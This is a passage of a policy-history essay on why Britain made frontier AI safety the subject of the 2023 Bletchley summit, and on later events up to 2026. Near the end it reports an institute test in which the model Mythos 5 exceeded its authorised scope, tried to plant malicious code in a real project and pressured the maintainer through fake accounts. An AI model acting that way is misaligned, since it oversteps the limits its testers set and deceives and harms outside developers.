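This motive can also explain why loss of control was on the agenda, which the other three explain badly. Misuse is a slightly awkward subject for a meeting with China, because it includes cyberattacks, and Britain had publicly accused Chinese hackers of a very large one. Many delegates found the idea of machines escaping human control far-fetched, but it may have been the most diplomatic theme available because countries could discuss it without accusing each other.

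A host trying to please China would have put development and inclusion ahead of frontier safety. President Xi Jinping announced China's proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, the day after the new chip restrictions. According to Chatham House, he called for countries to work together on governing AI and opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures". The initiative's main themes were development and equal access. Wu repeated them at Bletchley when he asked for a stronger voice for developing countries and help in closing the gap between them and the countries leading in AI.

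That would not have pleased the Americans, because equal access to AI directly challenged their chip policy. Development was therefore one side's position more than common ground. The counter-argument partly holds, since a go-between needs a subject that neither side strongly dislikes, even if it is neither side's first choice. Xi's proposal also came more than four months after the summit was announced, so it could not have guided the choice of subject.

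A go-between could also have held a summit on the benefits of AI. China and the United States both agreed to the opening of the Bletchley Declaration, which welcomes cooperation on inclusive economic growth and sustainable development. A summit on AI for medicine and climate science could have drawn both powers with even less risk of a quarrel. But the declaration would have been duller, and it would have been harder to explain why the two countries needed to meet so urgently.

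In June 2023 it was also unclear whether China's leaders shared the fear of frontier AI. Some prominent Chinese academics had signed the May statement on extinction, but Henshall reported that people in China voiced such concerns less often than people in the West. According to Singer, concern among Chinese leaders grew mostly after Bletchley, when Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for measures to prevent loss of human control. In June British officials could only have guessed that the subject would appeal to Beijing. Researchers who followed Chinese debates about AI safety, such as those at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were best able to tell them that it would. If officials chose frontier safety as common ground on that advice, safety researchers influenced the choice.

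Drexel doubted that shared danger makes rivals cooperate. American diplomats had told him that when they tried to keep common problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks separate from the wider rivalry with China, China used them as bargaining chips. He also suggested that China might take part in safety talks to gain time for its own AI development. If he is right, the topic of frontier safety helped get China to attend but was unlikely to get it to act afterwards.

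### Relations after Bletchley

The two powers soon talked about AI without a British host. President Joe Biden and Xi met in California two weeks after Bletchley and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials held the first in Geneva in May 2024. Bletchley may have made this easier, but the California meeting also shows that the two governments could arrange talks themselves when they wanted to.

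China attended the next summit, in Seoul that same month, but didn't sign the Seoul Declaration. The reason isn't entirely clear, but Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) suggests that Chinese officials may have been reluctant to join arrangements they saw as Western. The Chinese company Zhipu did sign a set of safety commitments in Seoul. In Paris in February 2025, China supported the summit's statement, but Britain, which had offered to stand between China and the United States, refused to sign it, as did the United States (DW, 2025).

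AI was again a topic when President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026. That week Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed a worldwide system for governing AI that could include China, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). Interest in finding common ground with China has therefore continued after Britain's attempt to provide the meeting place ended.

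### What a go-between would have organised

| Fact to explain | What the wish to stand between the powers predicts | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A summit on AI | A meeting on some problem that neither power can solve alone; AI fits, but so do pandemics and climate change | Weak to moderate |
| Britain as host | A country that both powers will visit; Britain had American trust but was not neutral | Moderate |
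| November 2023 | An early date, before China settles its own policy; nothing that points to November | Weak |
| These guests | The United States and China, both at a high level and both in the main sessions | Strong for inviting China, weak for the separate session without it |
| Frontier safety | A danger that both powers share and that embarrasses neither; loss of control fits as well as misuse | Moderate if the aim existed before June, otherwise none |

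If Britain's only motive had been to stand between the United States and China, and ministers had held it before June, the summit might have had a 50% chance of being about frontier safety, 25% development, 15% investment and growth, and 10% ethics. If safety influence also played a part, the chance of frontier safety would again be 80%, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Starting from even odds, the choice of frontier safety would then imply a 62% chance that safety influence played a part. Each of the other three motives makes that choice less likely without outside influence.

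The dates weaken that result. Suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that ministers had this aim when they chose the subject. If they did not, frontier safety has the same 25% chance of being chosen as it would with a host who had no preference. The combined chance is about 31%, which raises the ratio to about 2.6 and the chance that safety influence played a part to 72%. If a British document from the spring of 2023 discussed inviting China, the estimate would move back towards 62%.

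## How the summit's subject was settled in 2023

Before the spring of 2023, ministers already wanted Britain to convene other countries and attract AI companies, and Sunak was far behind in the polls. None of this changed much during the year, but the government's plans for AI did. In late April ministers planned to spend £100 million helping Britain build and use large AI models. By mid-June they planned to spend the same money on safety research, ahead of an international summit on AI safety. By September they had narrowed the summit to risks from the most powerful systems.

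### April: a taskforce for British AI

The team that became the AI Safety Institute began as part of industrial policy. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, issued on 24 April, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to secure "sovereign capabilities" and the "broad adoption" of models like the one behind ChatGPT. The taskforce would invest in infrastructure and in AI for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers cited research suggesting that such models could triple the growth rate of national productivity.

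Ministers also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability so that the public and businesses would adopt AI with confidence. The announcement does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or extinction.

Matt Clifford, who later helped plan the summit, was already advising Sunak and Donelan on the taskforce while they looked for someone to chair it. He was there before and after the taskforce's purpose changed from adoption to safety, so his arrival alone can't explain the change. Sunak also had an AI adviser in Downing Street, Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur who had once worked for the Conservative minister Michael Gove.

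### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May

A month later Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and that Sunak thought Britain "well placed to lead" international discussion of safety measures. The company heads agreed to work with the taskforce, which would now "advance approaches to AI safety" as well as help to improve public services, but the statement does not mention a summit.

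Accounts of the meeting differ. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he wanted to know why the three had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to the summit Britain was planning and persuaded them to let the taskforce test their models before release. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on a 2024 Politico article, report instead that the company heads argued Britain could lead a summit.

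| Account | Who raised the risks | What happened about a summit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, May 2023 | Sunak and the company heads discussed them | No mention of one |
| TIME, January 2025 | Sunak | He invited the company heads to one that Britain was already planning |
| Ritchie and colleagues, July 2025 | Not specified | The company heads argued that Britain could lead one |
| Sunak on the Microsoft president's podcast, May 2026 | The company heads | He thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day that they had to do something |

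The dates in TIME's account conflict. The declaration it describes is the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The account can't be referring to a later meeting, because it places this one about three weeks before Sunak's speech of 12 June. The other prominent appeal that spring, the March letter calling for a pause, doesn't match the description either, because none of the three had signed it.

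Sunak could still have known about the extinction statement in advance. The Center for AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had verified signatories by email or personal contact, so the company heads may have signed before 24 May. One of them or an official may then have told Sunak. It is also quite possible that TIME's informants, recalling the meeting more than a year and a half later, combined it with something Sunak said afterwards. Hindsight may also have influenced their memory of a summit planned for November, since the government said only "this autumn" when it announced the summit in June.

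The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The government had intended since March to start an international dialogue on AI risk. If Sunak mentioned this and his visitors urged him to go ahead, some of those present could have remembered an invitation from him and others a suggestion from the visitors. The joint statement did not mention the summit, which is slight evidence that the plan was not yet firm, though ministers may have been saving the news for Sunak's visit to Washington.

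Sunak gives the company heads who visited him much of the credit. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalls that they described AI as improving ever faster, with large consequences for work, security and the state, and that the pace was "surprising even to them". A British official would rather tell a reporter that the prime minister questioned the company heads closely than that they gave him his policy. This part of Sunak's story is therefore a little more believable, because it makes him look less far-sighted than TIME's version does.

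Who first raised the risks matters fairly little to the dispute over the summit. The joint statement, written that day, shows that two weeks before he announced a summit on AI safety, the prime minister discussed existential threats with three people who were about to warn publicly of extinction from AI. The safety-influence explanation therefore passes its hoop test. If TIME is right that Sunak raised the risks himself, somebody must have alarmed him about them even earlier.

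### The extinction statement and the June announcement

The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The three company heads signed it, as did executives from Microsoft and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton had just left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. The statement was harder for a minister to dismiss than a warning from campaigners alone, which might be called ignorant of the technology, or from companies alone, which might be called advertising.

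Sunak announced the summit eight days later and cited the warning. The UK government said that delegates would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", and would agree measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. That description was broad enough to cover biased hiring software or faked videos. In June, Britain had chosen safety over growth or development as the summit's subject, but it had not yet limited the subject to frontier safety.

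On 18 June, ministers named Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said a "key focus" would be safety research before the summit. Ministers still spoke of "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of AI, but research into its dangers had replaced public-service pilots as the most prominent task. The budget remained £100 million, and Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the science secretary.

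The choice of Hogarth is more revealing than the new wording. Ritchie and colleagues list him among the signatories of the March letter calling for a pause. Ministers wanting a British rival to OpenAI could have found plenty of investors eager to help, yet they chose one who had asked developers to slow down. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. According to The New York Times, the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. Giving up the stake is good evidence of Hogarth's sincerity but little evidence of Sunak's.

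That summer the government asked the AI companies for the weights of their models. TIME reports that the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and that officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. The officials later admitted privately that asking had been a mistake. The request fits a government that wanted to examine the models closely and didn't yet know how. A government interested only in attracting AI companies would hardly have begun by asking for their weights.

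### September: from AI risks to frontier risks

The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September. It now said the summit would focus on risks that "the most powerful AI systems" created or made significantly worse, such as the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. That week, Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former G7 negotiator and the prime minister's other summit representative, were beginning formal discussions with other countries. Britain had therefore written its objectives before most of the bargaining began, so it chose the narrow focus itself and was not forced into it as a compromise with its guests.

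Three days later ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government then named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks in its introduction to the summit. The September announcement had not mentioned loss of control.

By this time researchers had been making suggestions for two months. According to *On the UK Summit*, a round-up of the preparations, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out on 10 July what the summit should try to accomplish. A week later a newsletter, Navigating AI Risks, advised the taskforce to work on risk assessment methods and to evaluate the most advanced models. One of the September objectives was to find areas for joint research, "including evaluating model capabilities". The resemblance is only weak evidence that these suggestions influenced the objectives, because companies and officials were also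 talking about testing, and in June Sunak had announced the companies' promise of access to their models.

Companies and researchers had also made "frontier AI" a common term. Ritchie and colleagues describe how people proposing regulation began to use it for the most powerful models, and how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The government then adopted the word "frontier" for its taskforce and summit.

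A change of minister doesn't explain the change of subject. Donelan put her name to the growth-focused white paper in March and the adoption taskforce in April. Chloe Smith was science secretary at the May meeting and when Hogarth took the job, but Donelan was back by September and launched the talks on frontier risks. She may have changed her mind, but more probably Downing Street was setting the direction.

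### What was different by the summer

Several things happened between the start of the year and the June announcement that might explain why ministers turned to safety.

| Possible cause | Date | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Success of ChatGPT | From November 2022 | Made AI urgent, but ministers already had ChatGPT in mind when they announced a taskforce for adoption |
| Letter calling for a pause | March 2023 | Concerned the right subject, but the April taskforce plan came a month later and showed little sign of alarm |
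| G7 summit in Hiroshima | May 2023 | Gave a reason for international talks, but the G7's own work was broader |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in London | May 2023 | Gave ministers more reason to please the two companies, but not to talk about extinction |
| Downing Street meeting and extinction statement | 24 and 30 May 2023 | Concerned the right subject, and came just before the announcement |
| Hogarth's appointment | 18 June 2023 | Too late to prompt the summit, but early enough to influence its narrower focus |

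The May opening date for both companies' London offices comes from the government's June announcement, but OpenAI did not announce its office until 28 June.

Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, thought the March letter had mattered most. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), he said that until then everyone in Britain, from Parliament to the executive, had been "asleep at the wheel". He was a critic of British policy and had no inside knowledge of Downing Street. He could still be right despite the delay between the letter and any visible change, since officials may have been preparing the April announcement for weeks and Sunak may have needed several warnings before he acted.

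The dates of the May meeting and the extinction statement fit better, but a cynic can accept this and still deny that anyone persuaded Sunak. The danger of AI became front-page news in May, and an ambitious prime minister may simply have seen an opportunity. On this account, his aims were the same in June as in April, and only the best way to achieve them had changed.

This is probably the best reading for those who think British interests were decisive. Even so, national interest alone does not explain the summit, because the people issuing the warnings created the opportunity. If they had kept quiet, ChatGPT would still have been famous, but a summit in 2023 might well have been about jobs, cheating in schools or false information. Whether Sunak was frightened or opportunistic matters a good deal for judging his character, but much less for judging what would have happened without the warnings,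 because he was responding to them either way.

Joe White, the British government's technology envoy to the United States, gave a different explanation. He told reporters just before the summit that Sunak had chosen existential risk so as not to duplicate work in other forums, such as the G7. His remark directly supports the argument that Britain wanted a subject that other forums had not taken up. But he spoke almost five months after the announcement and the day after the G7 published its code of conduct, when Britain badly needed to explain how its summit was different. He also called AI "a new class of challenge" for the whole world and said the summit was about making sure AI systems did not "get out of control", so he evidently saw no conflict between the two reasons.

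British officials also pointed out that some existing forums included mainly rich countries. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, among them China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. This was a good reason to invite a wide range of countries but a weak one for keeping the agenda narrow. Most of the nine had no company building frontier models, and several would probably have gained more from a discussion of access and development.

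### Pressure for a wider agenda

In October the public affairs firm Global Counsel found that political, business and academic figures in Britain and elsewhere were highly critical of the summit's narrow focus, according to PoliticsHome. The government's own preparatory events also produced objections. On 12 October the science department held a discussion with the British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences. Afterwards, the academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) warned that if policymakers concentrated on speculative, long-term risks, the public might lose confidence that anyone was dealing with present ones.

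Sunak's speech on 26 October did little to reassure such critics. He warned that in the most extreme and unlikely case "humanity could lose control of AI completely", and he published government papers on the risks of AI alongside the speech.

Four days later more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to him, including the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes their letter, which described a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted ministers to deal with harms people were already suffering. Employers were using algorithms to fire workers, lenders were profiling people unfairly by postcode, and police were using discredited software to predict crime.

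The letter came only two days before the summit, too late to change its subject. Its signatories also had less to offer Sunak than the company heads did. He needed OpenAI and Anthropic at Bletchley because they built the models, but he could hold the summit without the unions.

The American government was harder to ignore. On the day of Sunak's speech, the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023) announced that Kamala Harris would give a "major policy speech" in London on 1 November, the summit's opening day. According to ITPro Today, her office also helped get civil society leaders invited to Bletchley, amid concern that the British were favouring industry. These leaders included the researcher Deb Raji and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

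Harris spoke at the American embassy. A White House official said in a background note published by The American Presidency Project (2023) that the speech would define AI safety and urge countries to address the "full spectrum of risk", from possible catastrophes to bias, discrimination and misinformation. She was in effect defining the summit's central term more broadly than her hosts had. The National (2023) reported her argument that people who lost access to health care, or went to prison because facial recognition had misidentified them, would feel those harms as "existential".

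Harris's speech was a polite rebuke more than a break with Britain. She included catastrophic risks among the dangers of AI and came to Bletchley the next day. Biden's executive order was broader than the British agenda, but it also required agencies that fund biological research to guard against people using AI to engineer dangerous materials. The two governments disagreed mainly about how much attention to give present harms, and much less about whether severe risks deserved attention.

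### What Britain conceded

The government had already made some concessions before the open letter and Harris's speech. Its programme, published on 16 October, devoted one of four discussions of risk to election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality, and included a panel on AI in education. A draft of the summit's statement from the same day, reported in Fortune (2023), warned of catastrophic harm but also praised AI's "transformative opportunities" in health, education, science and clean energy. In the same report, one person familiar with the plans said these opportunities would be a prominent part of the summit.

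The rest of the programme was still about frontier AI. The other three discussions of risk covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. Even the fourth was officially about "the integration of frontier AI into society". This wording did not fit the open letter's complaints well, because the software that profiles borrowers or predicts crime is often much simpler than a frontier model. Later sessions were about what developers, governments and scientists should do to make frontier AI safer.

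Ministers dealt with most other subjects outside the summit. They held four official events with partners beforehand, including the one at the British Academy, and added more when many people wanted to take part. The UK government said it welcomed discussion of AI's "broadest possible impacts", while keeping the summit "predominantly focused" on frontier risks. It heard critics, gave them one session and invited some additional guests, but did not change the summit's subject.

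### Whether a prestige-seeker would have held firm

The government's narrow agenda drew public criticism. More than 100 groups and experts attacked the summit just before it opened, and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued for a broader idea of AI safety in public, a short journey from the conference. A host who cared only about prestige might have prevented much of this by giving half of the programme to present harms. Sunak could then have announced that Britain was leading on AI safety in every sense of the term, and Harris would have had less reason to argue for a broader definition.

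But this is a weaker test than it seems, because the narrow agenda also had benefits. It distinguished the summit from the G7's work, as White said, and it pleased the company heads. Hassabis defended the agenda, saying nobody should wait until "the eve of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to discuss its risks.

Ministers also could not have foreseen all the drawbacks of the subject when they chose it. Biden had supported the summit in June, and most of the public criticism came in October. By then, changing the summit's subject would have made a prime minister look weak, so even one who had never believed in the danger might have preferred to keep it.

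Keeping loss of control on the agenda is better evidence of motives beyond national interest than the narrow agenda as a whole. Ministers could have given it less prominence and concentrated on misuse, which American officials took seriously and fewer people found far-fetched. The summit would still have had a distinctive subject and probably the same guests. Instead, the government gave loss of control its own session in the October programme, and Sunak raised it again ten days later in his most important speech before the summit.

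Suppose, with invented figures, that after choosing frontier safety, a government interested only in its own advantage would have kept loss of control prominent 50% of the time, and a government influenced by the warnings would have done so 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, which turns even odds into a 64% chance that safety influence played a part. The first figure is not lower because a self-interested government might have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of changing course, or might have wanted a theme on which China and the United States could agree. Someone who thinks that dropping loss of control in October would have done Sunak almost no harm should choose a lower figure, which would make the government's persistence stronger evidence of safety influence.

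## What Britain proposed before 2023 and did after 2024

Britain wanted a leading role in AI both before and after Sunak was prime minister. If that ambition were enough to make Britain hold a summit on frontier safety in 2023, one would expect signs of the same choice in other years.

### The London summit that peers proposed in 2018

The closest precedent for Bletchley is a proposal in *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The cross-party committee, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, urged the government to hold a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. Clement-Jones later criticised Sunak's white paper.

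The peers reasoned mainly from national advantage. Ministers had promised to put Britain "at the forefront of the AI and data revolution", and the committee asked what that could mean for a country of Britain's size. Microsoft told them that China and India had each produced 300,000 computer science graduates in a year when Britain produced 7,000. The chipmaker Nvidia cited a $5 billion AI investment by the government of Tianjin, a single Chinese city. Witnesses were more likely to doubt than to believe that Britain could match American and Chinese spending, and the peers concluded that vague talk of "leading" in AI was unrealistic and unhelpful.

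They looked instead for a role that both powers had left open. They thought the United States was unlikely to lead on ethics, because its government seemed uninterested in AI and a few companies dominated the American industry. China showed few signs of wanting to limit the state's use of the technology. They thought Britain could become a pioneer in ethical AI, using its universities, law firms, financial technology companies, the BBC and its long diplomatic experience. According to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), Clement-Jones also expected ethics to help business, because people would trust the technology and use it.

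The summit the committee proposed was very different from Bletchley. It would be open to all interested governments, companies large and small, academics and civil society, "on as equal a footing as possible". Delegates would write a common framework for developing and using AI ethically, in line with existing international arrangements. The committee's own suggestions for an ethical code covered the common good, fairness, privacy and education. It also proposed that AI should never have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people, the suggestion closest to the later concern with control.

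The peers had considered superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass human intellect, and set it aside. They wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They meant prejudice in automated decisions, the power of companies that hold large amounts of data, and lost jobs.

They reached this view despite contact with people who worried about AI's dangers. They visited DeepMind, and at Cambridge researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence warned them of an international race in which countries might disregard safety. They also cited a report on malicious uses of AI from a group that included OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The warning about a race affected their argument, since they wanted Britain to steer AI in a more cooperative direction, but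 they did not propose a summit about extreme risks.

### Why no summit followed

Ministers replied in June 2018, in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018). Their joint answer to the summit recommendation and a more general one about shaping AI did not mention a summit. They wrote that they were making Britain "a global leader on artificial intelligence", the kind of claim the peers had just criticised. As evidence they listed three new bodies, including a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and a package of up to £950 million for the industry.

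The government gave no reason for passing over the summit. Brexit was taking up much of its diplomatic effort, and Theresa May resigned as prime minister in 2019. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence couldn't press for a summit because it had ceased to exist when it published its report. Other governments were also moving faster. In May 2019, OECD members agreed on principles for trustworthy AI, which covered much of what the peers had wanted a London summit to agree. A summit on principles would have been out of date by December 2020, when, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020), another Lords committee reviewed progress and wanted the government to stop deciding what the ethics of AI were and start applying them.

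The 2018 proposal supports the national-interest explanation of why Britain would host. A group of British politicians proposed a global AI summit in London five years before Bletchley, without the prompting of ChatGPT or a visit from Sam Altman, largely by asking what would benefit the country. But the same reasoning led them to focus on ethics. The government shared their ambitions but preferred to spend its money and attention at home, which suggests that national interest did not make an AI summit on any subject very likely in an ordinary year.

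### The strategy and the forum of 2021

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *National AI Strategy* (2021) set out a ten-year plan by Boris Johnson's government to make Britain a "global AI superpower". Most of the plan concerned skills, data, computing power, investment and the spread of AI through the economy, but near the end ministers wrote that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system is one that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

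Ministers promised in response that the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety, and that officials would work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The second promise was the last of ten actions on governing AI, and the strategy's summary listed it among those that would take a year or more. For international work, ministers relied on the OECD, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, and did not propose a summit on the subject.

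The language of AI safety researchers had entered British policy by September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and 18 months before the technology strategy that mentioned "existential risks". This makes it less likely that the company heads introduced ministers to the idea in May 2023. It also shows that a government could have national ambitions, know about the danger and still do little about it.

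Two months later ministers had a good opportunity to do more when they hosted the Future Tech Forum at the Science Museum in London. Johnson had announced the meeting at the United Nations in 2019, according to Nadine Dorries, the digital secretary, in *Future Tech Forum*. Dorries told the guests that almost all experts expected machines to become more intelligent than humans within the century, then moved on to misinformation, online abuse, and authoritarian governments that track and repress people. The opening session was on technology and democracy.

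More than 20 "like-minded democratic countries" took part in the Future Tech Forum. According to the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum* (2021), they discussed technology for cutting carbon emissions, health data, access to data more generally, and a free and open internet. The government's summary mentions AI only as a tool for better health care. Ministers also signed three agreements with Singapore at the event, including one on digital trade, according to the UK Government's *UK signs series of international digital agreements at first Future Tech Forum*. In her foreword to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Future Tech Forum Chair’s Report*, Dorries described two competing visions of the digital future, one of them authoritarian, a framing that left no place for China at the meeting.

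| Year | Plan or event | Main subject | Guests | Extreme risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | London summit proposed by the Lords committee; never held | A framework for ethical AI | All interested governments, companies, academics, civil society | Considered and set aside |
| 2021 | Future Tech Forum | Climate, health, data, open internet | Over 20 democracies, with companies and academics | A remark in the opening speech |
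| 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Frontier safety | 28 countries including China, the EU, leading AI companies | The main subject |
| 2027 | Britain's G20 presidency, as planned in late 2026 | Human control of AI | G20 members | At the top of the agenda |

### How far the earlier cases count against national interest

Those who think national interest was enough can use the 2018 proposal to argue that Britain's reasoning stayed the same. The peers chose ethics because neither the United States nor China was leading on it. By 2023 the OECD and UNESCO had both dealt with ethics, so the same reasoning would have required a new subject, and frontier safety was available.

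The 2021 forum is harder to fit into this argument. Even fewer others had taken up frontier safety then than in 2023, and the government had just written that it took the danger seriously. Evidently, ministers needed more than an unclaimed subject they already knew about before they would hold a summit on it. In 2021 there was no ChatGPT and no public statement about extinction, and the argument from 2023 doesn't show which absence mattered more.

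The earlier cases change the estimates only a little. Suppose someone thinks national interest alone gives frontier safety either a 20% or a 40% chance of being the subject of a British technology summit, considers the two figures equally likely, and so uses 30%. The chance that both the 2018 proposal and the 2021 forum would be about something else is 64% (0.8 × 0.8) if the lower figure is right and 36% if the higher one is. The lower figure is therefore about 1.8 times as likely as the higher one, and the estimate falls from 30% to about 27%.

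The circumstances differed too much to justify even this small change. In 2018 no AI system could hold a sustained conversation or write a useful program, so it was sensible for the peers to concentrate on mundane risks. They also didn't have to organise the summit they recommended, and a committee that wants to hear everybody may favour a broader agenda than a prime minister would. The comparison shows that British ambition did not lead to a focus on frontier safety under earlier conditions. But the technology improved and the warnings grew louder at the same time between 2018 and 2023, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the people giving the warnings from the effect of the systems they were warning about.

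### Labour's programme for growth

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It had not introduced them by January 2026, when a minister told peers he could not speculate about further legislation, according to the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Britain still relied on existing laws and non-binding principles, as the House of Lords Library explained.

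The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, put far more effort into the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which his government published in January 2025. The plan proposed increasing public computing power twentyfold by 2030, creating special zones where developers could build data centres more quickly, and using AI much more widely in public services. These measures are close to what one would have expected from Sunak's summit if its purpose was to attract AI companies. Matt Clifford, who had helped to plan Bletchley, wrote the plan and also recommended that the government continue to support and expand the AI Safety Institute. The government agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations.

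In the January 2026 debate, some peers wanted an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports that a minister replied for the government that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI. National interest and safety conflicted here, at least on the peers' view of safety, and the government put growth first. Yet the same minister called the institute "world-leading" and told the House with some pride that it had tested more than 30 models.

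### Paris and the institute's new name

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. The British government said the text was too weak, though its refusal is easy to interpret as a retreat from safety or as loyalty to Washington. Twycross (2025), a culture minister in the Lords, wrote to another peer that Britain had agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, but that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. At the time, a government spokesperson had also complained that it did not deal sufficiently with national security.

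That explanation is consistent with a continued interest in severe risks, but a minister who wanted to avoid offending the Americans would also have had good reason to give it. The refusal is better evidence about Britain's other aims. A government that still wanted above all to act as an intermediary between the United States and China would probably have signed, since China did and staying out with very few other countries was unlikely to help Britain bring governments together.

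Three days after the Paris summit ended in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to commit cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration was more comfortable with the word "security". Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

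But the change brought the institute closer to the frontier-safety agenda in one respect. Kyle dropped bias, which critics of Bletchley had wanted to receive more attention, and kept severe misuse. The institute's researchers also continued to study whether models do what people intend. If Labour's ministers had thought that national interest required giving up frontier safety, a change of government and a hostile White House gave them a good opportunity to close the institute, but they kept it under a new name.

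### The institute's standing in 2026

By 2026 the institute had become one of Britain's main claims to importance in AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its staff with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and note that ten other countries had set up similar bodies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems. Sunak had hoped for a role like this when he offered the institute's work to the world.

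The AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos models brought it attention, some of it unwelcome. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July in which Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Nobody was harmed, and the staff tightened their controls. The incident embarrassed a body whose job is to test models safely, but it also gave the British government first-hand evidence of a model acting outside its limits, a kind of problem that many delegates at Bletchley had found far-fetched.

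The institute's influence depended on companies choosing to cooperate, because it has no legal power to make them hand over a model. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had done so. Later that month the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute got its access back after 17 days but can no longer take it for granted. The White House's request shows that the United States valued early access enough to want to control it, and that Britain had it only with American consent.

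Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, relied heavily on the institute when he spoke to a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026. He quoted a letter from its staff, who believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset" (transcript published by Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

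Burnham said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, and aim for a "Manchester Compact" based on human control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman. The same three had visited Sunak in May 2023. Burnham was already due to convene the G20 and had promised in September that AI would lead its agenda. He said his intervention that day had come from conversations with the companies, the institute and other leaders. He also pointed to recent cyberattacks, including one on the work and pensions ministry. Investigations were continuing, but he said the speed and nature of that attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it.

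### How an institution can change the national interest

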